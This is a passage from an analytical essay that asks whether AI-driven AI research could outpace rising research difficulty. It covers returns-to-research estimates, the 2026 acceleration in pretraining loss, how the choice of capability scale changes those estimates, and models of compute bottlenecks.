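The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. A tenfold gain is about 2.1 triplings, so if efficiency grows tenfold while effort triples, r is about 2.1. r is above 1 whenever efficiency grows by a larger factor each year than effort does. The table shows r for other combinations of growth rates.

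| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 |

An estimate of exactly 1 is therefore a result of rounding and should not be taken as evidence that AI research sits on the threshold. The choice of efficiency estimate affects r the most. If effort triples, moving from the lowest to the highest efficiency estimate raises r almost sixfold, while assuming that effort doubles instead of triples changes r by a factor of 1.6.

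Forethought's best guess is that r is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with hardware held constant, which covers most of the table. If the 1 to 4 range counted only efficiency gains, and efficiency rose fourfold a year, research effort would have to grow fourfold a year for r to be 1 and 41% a year for r to be 4. But the guess also counts improvements that efficiency measures miss, so r could be high even if effort grew faster than this calculation implies.

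The figures in the ratio also differ in scope and period. The tripling of efficiency covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, while the input data cover whole companies from 2022 onwards. If staff moved from pretraining to later stages, effort on pretraining grew more slowly than the company did, and r for pretraining is higher. Growth at a few companies can also overstate growth in the whole field, as it did for Intel. AI companies hire from universities and each other, and use published ideas from outside.

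In one respect, the growth ratio should work better here than it did for chess, because faster growth in effort brings a field closer to balanced growth sooner, provided the constants in the Jones law don't change. Under that law, a small gap between actual and balanced growth closes at a rate of λ times the growth rate of effort. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39 and testing growing by 23% a year, half of the gap remains after about eight years. If effort triples each year, the same λ halves the gap in about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues make the related argument that efficiency has grown steadily enough for balanced growth to be a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect this to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development. Data that OpenAI published two months later cast doubt on whether efficiency growth had stayed steady.

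### The change in pretraining loss in 2026

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare models by how well they predict text, measured by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and published OpenAI's own record. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that as a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.

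*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to models from late 2026. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it. On this fit, about 60% of the total improvement since late 2022 came in the last nine months.

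The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's updated range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It also reports that two broad indices of AI capabilities show no matching break.

### Why the break undermines the formula

The growth-ratio method drops a term that is zero only in balanced growth. Without that assumption, the Jones law gives

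r = g_A/g_I + (proportional rate of change of g_A)/(βg_I).

If a surge in effort is raising the growth rate of A, the second term is positive and the simple ratio is too low. For example, with β = 1 and effort tripling each year, a sevenfold increase in g_A over one year would make the second term about 1.8, which is larger than the entire estimate of 1.

The formula also assumes that the pace constant θ stays the same. If θ rises once, because of a new method or a better organised company, growth jumps and then gradually slows, and the simple ratio is too high until growth settles. An analyst who sees only the jump cannot tell whether to adjust r up or down.

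A change in effort alone is an unlikely explanation. To raise g_A sevenfold at a given level of A, effort would have to rise sevenfold if λ is 1, and 130-fold if λ is 0.4. Nothing in the data on staff or chips suggests that effort rose that far above its normal trend within a few months.

A purely algorithmic explanation is even harder to accept because loss is not the same as A. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed proportion of the remaining avoidable loss, so loss falls more and more slowly when effective compute grows at a steady rate. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the growth rate of effective compute has to rise at least sevenfold.

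Suppose that before 2026 OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at the industry's usual pace of 12-fold a year, with efficiency tripling and training computation quadrupling. A growth rate seven times as high would multiply effective compute by 12^7, or about 36 million, each year, which is not credible. Either OpenAI's pretraining was progressing far more slowly than the industry norm before the break, or the measurements distort the trend.

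### Causes other than falling difficulty

There is good evidence that progress was slow before the break. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training stages and reasoning models.

A forum comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a possible explanation for both the slow period and the break. According to the comment, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The solution also let the company use computing power that it had been unable to put into larger runs. The comment presents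 this as the default hypothesis, to be kept unless someone finds a better one.

A backlog of this kind can distort the growth ratio. Suppose research effort triples each year and produces a threefold efficiency gain each year, so the true r is 1. If no gains appear in finished models for two years and the gains from all three years appear in the third, measured efficiency stays flat for two years and then rises 27-fold. The growth ratio is 0 in each of the first two years and 3 in the third, although research became neither easier nor harder. Only the average over all three years equals the true value of 1.

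Anthropic's record fits this explanation. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If pretraining research had suddenly become easier for everyone, the two companies' curves should have steepened by more similar amounts. The comparison is rough because the companies tested their models on different data.

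Larger training runs could produce the same pattern without any algorithmic progress. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better algorithms. Without the training computation figures, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the residual for the 13 models.

The measurements may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart omits some real progress in 2024 and makes the early trend look flatter than it was. thezvi reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test sample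 is small. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the break.

The results also depend on the test material. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data among the things companies adjust to improve pretraining. A model trained on a larger proportion of code would predict OpenAI's internal code better, even if it were no better at predicting other text.

Research may really have sped up. OpenAI's use of coding agents grew enormously in the first half of 2026, around the time of the break. But a model released in February or March must have started training earlier, so agents are very unlikely to have caused the first part of the change. They could have contributed more to later models. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with help from AI.

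Later models offer a partial test of whether a backlog caused the break. If it did, loss should decline more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare chips. By November 2026 this had not clearly happened. OpenAI's newest internal model had a lower loss than any model it had released, and 机器之心 reports a sharp drop in loss for an internal Anthropic model from the same month. Anthropic had no comparable two-year stall, so its drop is harder to attribute to a backlog, though a larger training run could still explain it.

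## Choosing a scale for machine intelligence

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, but two broad indices of AI capability showed no matching speedup. Such disagreements are harder to settle for AI than for chips, because intelligence has no agreed unit comparable to a transistor count. The choice of scale alone can move an estimate of r from far below 1 to well above it.

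### How rescaling changes β and r

Suppose that one analyst measures a chip by its number of transistors, A, and another by the number along one edge, which is the square root of A. More generally, let the second measure be B = A^k. B grows k times as fast as A, and substituting it into the Jones law gives

(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθB^(−β/k)I^λ.

The effort exponent λ stays the same, β is divided by k, and r is multiplied by k. Counting along one edge of a chip (k = 1/2) lowers the baseline r for chips from 5.2 to 2.6 and raises β from 0.19 to 0.38, even though the chips and the researchers are the same. Similarly, the drug data did not determine the gain per drug, which had to be assumed.

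Multiplying A by a constant, as when converting minutes to hours, does not affect r, but adding a constant does, because the growth rate of A is its change divided by its level.

When the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady percentage rate, its logarithm grows at a falling percentage rate. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and the natural logarithm of 2,300 is 7.7. Growth of 35% a year adds 0.35 to the logarithm each year. That is 4.5% of the 1971 value, but only 1.5% of the 22.6 that the logarithm had reached by 2014.

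In any field with a positive β, rescaling can even remove rising difficulty. If we measure progress by B = exp(A^β/β) instead of A, the Jones law becomes (1/B)(dB/dt) = θI^λ, which has no term for rising difficulty.

To choose between a measure X, its logarithm and its exponential, Erdil and colleagues propose using whichever would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did. This rule excludes the scale just described, on which exponentially growing effort would produce faster-than-exponential growth. It also explains why they exponentiated Elo ratings for chess. But it does not distinguish between A and A^k, because if one grows exponentially, so does the other. The rule therefore leaves r undetermined unless something else fixes the unit.

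### Benchmark scores

The simplest measure of AI capability is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. This share cannot exceed 100%, so scores on every benchmark must eventually level off, however fast models improve.

Test scores distort the rate of progress long before they reach their maximum. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year and its score follows the S-shaped logistic curve common in testing. It would score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

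*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some regions and compresses others. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard math problems. A 20-percentage-point jump could mean that a model got much better at math, or that it learned one skill needed for 60 similar problems. The essay argues that benchmarks can roughly rank models, but that the shape of the curve doesn't support conclusions about the speed of progress.

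### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks avoids the ceiling, because harder tests take over as models master the easier ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

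C and D affect the predictions only through their difference, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method to updated data, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

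In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5 (90% interval 159 to 166). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These data predate the models released in autumn 2026.

The spacing of the scale comes from the assumed curve. On a benchmark with α = 1, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. This follows from the logistic curve, not from evidence that the two steps take equal skill. The index also reduces each model's capability to one number. Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, so the mix of benchmarks affects the ranking.

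The choice of scale can also affect apparent changes in speed. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress on their scale nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on other measures but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no external tools.

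### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in human working time instead of abstract points. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time people take, not the time the model takes.

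OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, reports that recent models have a doubling time of about three and a half months on a larger set of tasks. If research effort triples each year, the growth-ratio method gives an r of 1.1 for the seven-month doubling time and 2.2 for the shorter one.

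Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and a familiar meaning, and the essay on the Y-axis problem lists them among the more natural measures. But equal multiples of working time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

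They also estimated each model's ability directly, as a score like the ECI. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's method therefore comes close to exponentiating an ability score, using human working time to set the exponent.

The newest models have no measured time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the available tasks take people at most about 30 hours. Measurements had already become imprecise. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

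### Computation saved

Algorithmic efficiency has the clearest unit of the candidates, since halving the training computation means the same thing to every analyst. But it depends on the scale of training, and it does not measure what a better model can do.

The index of Ho and colleagues shows that computation and capability are only loosely connected. They compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where the methods stayed the same, and found that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation. Gaining one unit of capability took about 380 times as much computation on average, but about 150 times for Llama 2 and 4,000 times for Llama 3.1. They estimate from this that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability sixfold each year, but the range across the three generations and their error margins runs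 from no reduction to 50-fold.

### One record on four scales

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 2.4 years later. Ho and colleagues rate their capabilities at 1.60 and 2.65. The same paper gives formulas for converting a capability C into other units. The predicted time horizon in minutes is exp(3.69C − 4.58), and the equivalent training computation is proportional to exp(C/0.168). The table applies the growth-ratio method to each scale, assuming that research effort tripled each year and that λ is 1.

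| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth per year | r | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 7% | 0.07 | 15 |
| Capability with WinoGrande as zero | 1.60 | 2.65 | 23% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Predicted time horizon | 4 minutes | 3 hours | 5-fold | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Equivalent training computation | 1 | 520 | 13-fold | 2.4 | 0.42 |

These values show how the choice of scale affects r. The first two rows use nearly the same index, but r differs threefold between them because the zero is in a different place. The last two rows use exponentials of that index, and r exceeds 1 in both. The values are not serious estimates of the returns to AI research, because they attribute all the gains from larger training runs to researchers.

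Only the exponential versions satisfy Erdil and colleagues' rule, because the index rises by roughly equal amounts each year while effort multiplies. But the rule permits exp(mC) for any positive m, and r is about 0.4 times m. Basing the scale on human working time gives m = 3.69, and basing it on training computation gives m = 5.95. A scale with m below 2.5 would satisfy the rule equally well and put r below 1.

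Comparing models by months of progress removes some of this ambiguity. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks apart, the ECI rose by 3%, from 150 to 155, while METR's estimated horizon rose by 145%, from 293 to 719 minutes. At the recent pace on each scale, both gains equal a little over four months of progress. This comparison cannot show whether progress in general is speeding up, because it measures each gain against the recent trend.

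### Whether percentage gains are the right yardstick

Guzey and colleagues questioned Bloom and colleagues' use of percentage gains, and so did many participants at a conference that the blogger Scott Alexander describes in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*. The participants thought it unfair to compare a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of scientists.

Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, replied that discoveries in chipmaking naturally bring percentage improvements. A material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets about 5% more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip used to hold a hundred or a million. This is a good argument for measuring chip progress in percentages, and it also applies to a training method that saves 5% of computation at any scale. It doesn't justify measuring gains in the ECI as percentages, because even the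 ECI's zero point is set by convention.

Alexander accepts the measurements but disputes that they are surprising. He argues that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis, and that the alternative leads to absurd results. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would have gone from 2% a year in 1930 to about 50%. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million by 2018. Likewise, if ten founders of psychology produced ten revolutionary insights in a generation, today's hundred thousand psychologists should produce a hundred thousand.

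These examples are persuasive evidence against the assumption that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed growth rate indefinitely, but they do not show how large β is. Alexander concedes that calling something a null hypothesis does not explain it. He favors the "low-hanging fruit" explanation, but heavy duplication of work (a low λ) would also stop progress from rising in proportion to the workforce.

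His straight lines also use different scales, so "constant progress" means different things depending on the axis. Transistor counts follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while gains in life expectancy follow one on a linear axis. With research effort growing exponentially in both cases, the growth-ratio method gives a stable r for transistors but an r that drifts towards zero for life expectancy.

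### Brain evolution as evidence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky examines the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. He does this without a time series of research spending, and one of his main sources of evidence is the evolution of the human brain.

This comparison uses natural selection in place of research effort. Over roughly three million years, selection enlarged our ancestors' brains from about 450 cubic centimetres to about 1,350. Yudkowsky argues that this history is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, because the later steps towards human intelligence did not take vastly more time or selection than the earlier ones.

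Here too, the growth rate depends on the scale. Brain volume only tripled, while the ability to do science went from nothing to something, which has no finite growth rate. Yudkowsky's case relies on the consequences of intelligence being much larger than the change in the brain that produced them.

The evidence is suggestive but weak as an estimate of β. Nobody has a record of how strongly selection favored intelligence, and that selection may have intensified as cleverer rivals made intelligence more valuable. Culture also makes output harder to measure, because people had brains of modern size for many thousands of years before they had science. Early humans did not redesign their own brains, so their evolution is evidence about how hard it was to improve intelligence, but not about what happens when the improved intelligence helps with the research.

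### Research capacity as the unit

Judging whether AI progress would feed on itself requires a measure of how much research a system can do, not a general measure of intelligence. One could define A as the number of human researchers whose combined output a system matches when run on a fixed stock of chips. Then, if AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A by definition, and the threshold for r is 1.

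An analyst can also keep another scale and measure how research capacity changes along it. Suppose capacity is proportional to A^η, where η (eta) is the percentage increase in research capacity from a 1% increase in A. If research effort is also proportional to A^η, the Jones law implies that progress accelerates when ηr is greater than 1. Replacing A by A^k multiplies r by k but divides η by k, so the product stays the same.

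GPT-4 and GPT-5 illustrate this. Suppose research capacity rose tenfold between the two models, a figure invented for this example. Then η is 13 on the ECI scale, 0.59 on the time-horizon scale and 0.37 on the computation scale, but multiplying each by the r for that scale gives 0.87 every time. If capacity had risen 20-fold, all three products would be 1.14. The dividing line, a product of 1, is a 14-fold rise in capacity, because research effort rose 14-fold in those 2.4 years. A real test for fixed hardware would also have to remove the gains from larger training runs.

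Cunningham and colleagues use the same principle when they multiply the effect of better algorithms on capability by the effect of capability on research. They can therefore use the ECI without assuming that a point on it means anything by itself.

Market demand can anchor a scale in a similar way. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast advances at the frontier erode demand for existing models. It multiplies the effect of capability on demand by the growth of capability. Two capability indices gave rates within 3% of each other. This was an easy test, since the indices had a correlation of 0.95, but the method would also work for less similar indices.

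Research capacity itself remains unmeasured. Surveys record how much faster technical staff think AI makes them, and benchmarks record performance on selected research tasks, but neither measures how much a whole laboratory's progress would change if its AI systems improved. The effect of an improvement on research output may also depend on how capable the system already is. A gain that lets a system handle the last step of a project without human help could raise output far more than an earlier gain of the same size.

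Measuring machine intelligence by the equivalent number of human researchers also has a limit. A thousand average mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would, so some AI systems would not be equivalent to any number of ordinary researchers.

Even a perfect measure of research capacity would cover only one kind of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. A system could become much better at making training cheaper while improving slowly at medicine or management. The test would correctly show that AI research was accelerating, but not how fast other abilities were improving.

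## Whether AI research by AI could outrun rising difficulty

Research productivity has fallen in most of the fields economists have measured. Critics of the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own development expect the same decline in AI research. Their opponents reply that AI could supply researchers faster than the work gets harder. The rough figures available in 2026 suggest that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is getting stronger, but is not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

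### The case from other fields

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the critics' case at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). This hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In the version Thorstad attacks, growth accelerates and continues until machines are several orders of magnitude ahead. That claim is demanding because intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to rise a thousandfold, and most supporters expect a faster rise.

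Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas get harder to find. The evidence includes the records for drugs, chips and farming. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their real spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing people with AI would not remove the problem, because fishing-out, in which researchers make the easy discoveries first and are left with harder ones, "is a feature of problems, not agents". AI researchers might, however, avoid another cause of falling productivity, the growing time people need to learn what others have discovered.

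This is a good reason to expect a positive β in AI research, but acceleration depends on r, which can be above or below 1 when β is positive. Thorstad's examples do not show which it is. The chip record gives an r of about 5, so chip progress would have accelerated if better chips had added research effort in proportion to their improvement. The drug record is not enough to estimate r. The American economy, with an r of about 0.27, would have supported the argument better.

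Thorstad adds, correctly, that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes a large one over many cycles of self-improvement. But the number of automated researchers also grows with each cycle. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, ten doublings of A make each further percentage gain 32 times harder, while the number of automated researchers rises 1,024-fold. The decline in productivity stops the acceleration only if β rises or λ falls along the way.

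Physical limits could have that effect, and here Thorstad's case is more convincing. Many quantities have grown at an accelerating rate for a while, then levelled off. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and reached an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. That result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, since a steady yearly gain in chess rating corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency.

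*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defines the singularity only as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. This weaker hypothesis is easier to defend because such a period could end long before machines were thousands of times more intelligent than people.

### More researchers against harder problems

In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson model research as getting harder over time. They argue that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r, the ratio of the two growth rates, above 1. If so, an AI workforce that grew as it improved its own software would more than make up for the added difficulty.

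They also expect a jump in speed at the start, because soon after AI became able to do all AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. This jump does not require r to be above 1. If there were a hundred times as many researchers and λ were 0.5, progress would at first be ten times as fast.

What happens next depends on r. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, r is 0.5 and the growth rate is inversely proportional to A, so a tenfold jump in speed would wear off once A had risen tenfold. AI research could therefore speed up sharply for a short time without any self-sustaining acceleration.

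Forethought discusses two obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. Better algorithms can shorten training. Suppose a training run initially takes three months and each generation doubles efficiency. If a company uses a factor of √2 from each doubling to shorten the next run, ten generations take about 10 months instead of 30, but each generation improves by less than it could have.

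### A test with three factors

The threshold of r = 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people and AI share the work, better AI raises research effort by a smaller proportion. Cunningham and colleagues derive a test for this mixed case by tracing the feedback loop in which more efficient algorithms make models more capable, capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms.

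They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Let p be the number of index points gained when ln A rises by 1, with training computation fixed. Let u be the rise in ln I from one more index point. Research effort is then proportional to A raised to the power u × p, and substituting this into the Jones law gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ × u × p − β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ × u × p is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β turns this into

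r × u × p > 1.

The three factors are the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to capability and the response of capability to efficiency. If AI does all the research and effort is proportional to A, then u × p = 1 and the test is simply whether r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that the factors stay constant, so passing the test would show only that progress was accelerating at that moment.

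They set r at 1 because efficiency and effort each triple every year. For p they use 6.5, the slope of a regression of index scores on the logarithm of training computation. This assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in computation. Each doubling of efficiency then adds 4.5 points.

With these values, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching from the older model to the newer one had made its research 15% more productive.

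No study measures u directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is

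u = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well short of 1. On these figures, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, when it would have to double it. Effort would have needed to rise about 12-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold.

The result depends on r as much as on the uplift. The table gives the product for three values of r and three sizes of uplift over the same 16 points. An r of 2.1 corresponds to the highest estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year.

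| Uplift over 16 points | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes, which pairs the fourfold uplift with the fastest estimate of efficiency growth. Anyone who accepts both estimates should conclude that progress is already accelerating by itself.

The value of p may be too high. Newer models tend to use both more training computation and better methods, so in a regression across models of different ages, the estimated effect of computation can include gains that came from better methods. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, which kept methods roughly fixed, implies only about 3.8 index points per unit of ln A. That would lower the product from 0.56 to 0.33.

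### How strongly better AI raises research effort

The fourfold uplift is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because employees were judging their own productivity and their employer's product. In the wider METR survey, technical workers estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A METR study from early 2025, which measured experienced programmers' productivity as well as asking them about it, found that AI had made them less productive.

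Even an accurate figure for the gain in staff productivity would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs experiments. If staff have a weight of one third in research effort, making them four times as productive raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That is a gain of 2.9% per index point, which lowers the product to 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that u can also be estimated from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, u equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, multiplied by the proportional increase in agents' computing that is worth as much as one index point. Older research puts that increase between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, agents would have to take up about 50% of research spending at the higher value and slightly more than 100% at the lower one. Agents' share is unknown outside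 the companies. The older research also predates agents that can work for hours, so it may undervalue capability.

There are good reasons to think u is rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points does not show this difference. Suppose uplift was 1.4-fold after the first 8 points and fourfold after all 16. Uplift would then have grown by about 4% per point in the first half and 14% in the second, and the product for the second half alone would be 0.85.

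Automation itself can make the response steeper. Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the law of motion, argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. In the extreme case where AI does its tasks instantly and people do the rest one after another, automating the first 10% of the work speeds up research by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles its speed. In Tadepalli's model, better technology both yields more AI research from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

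AI models have also improved on some tests of research skill. Anthropic compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution runs out quickly. In a METR experiment from July 2026, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People continued to find improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run, but they are consistent with AI finding the easy improvements and then stalling. If newer agents keep making progress for longer, u is higher than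 this experiment implies.

### When experiments are the scarce input

A large workforce is of little use if it has to queue for computers. To model this, Whitfill and Wu replace research effort in the Jones law with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing power for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing, but if it is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve.

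If K and L both equal 1 today, with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, then F is 1. As L grows without bound while K stays fixed, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and F approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. With λ = 1, progress could therefore be at most 32 times as fast, however many researchers were added. The table shows the speed-up for other cases.

| σ | ρ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
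|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

On fixed hardware, the condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r still only has to exceed 1. If σ equals 1, (1 − γ)r has to exceed 1, so r must be above 3 when γ, the weight on computing, is two thirds. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if research gets easier as it advances (a negative β), which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

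They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its computing per researcher by σ%. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58. If this estimate is right, labour can readily replace computing.

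The second version counts experiments instead of computing. As the best models get larger, a realistic test of a new idea needs more computation, so the price of each experiment rises. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments.

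The data are too weak to decide between the two results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of research computing. They assumed that it was always one third of training computing, which makes the number of large experiments constant. The assumption also puts the same series on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain the very close fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same result, but a ratio that changed over the decade would affect it.

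### Objections to a low ceiling

Skeptics often take σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times its current speed. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that such figures are a poor guide to AI.

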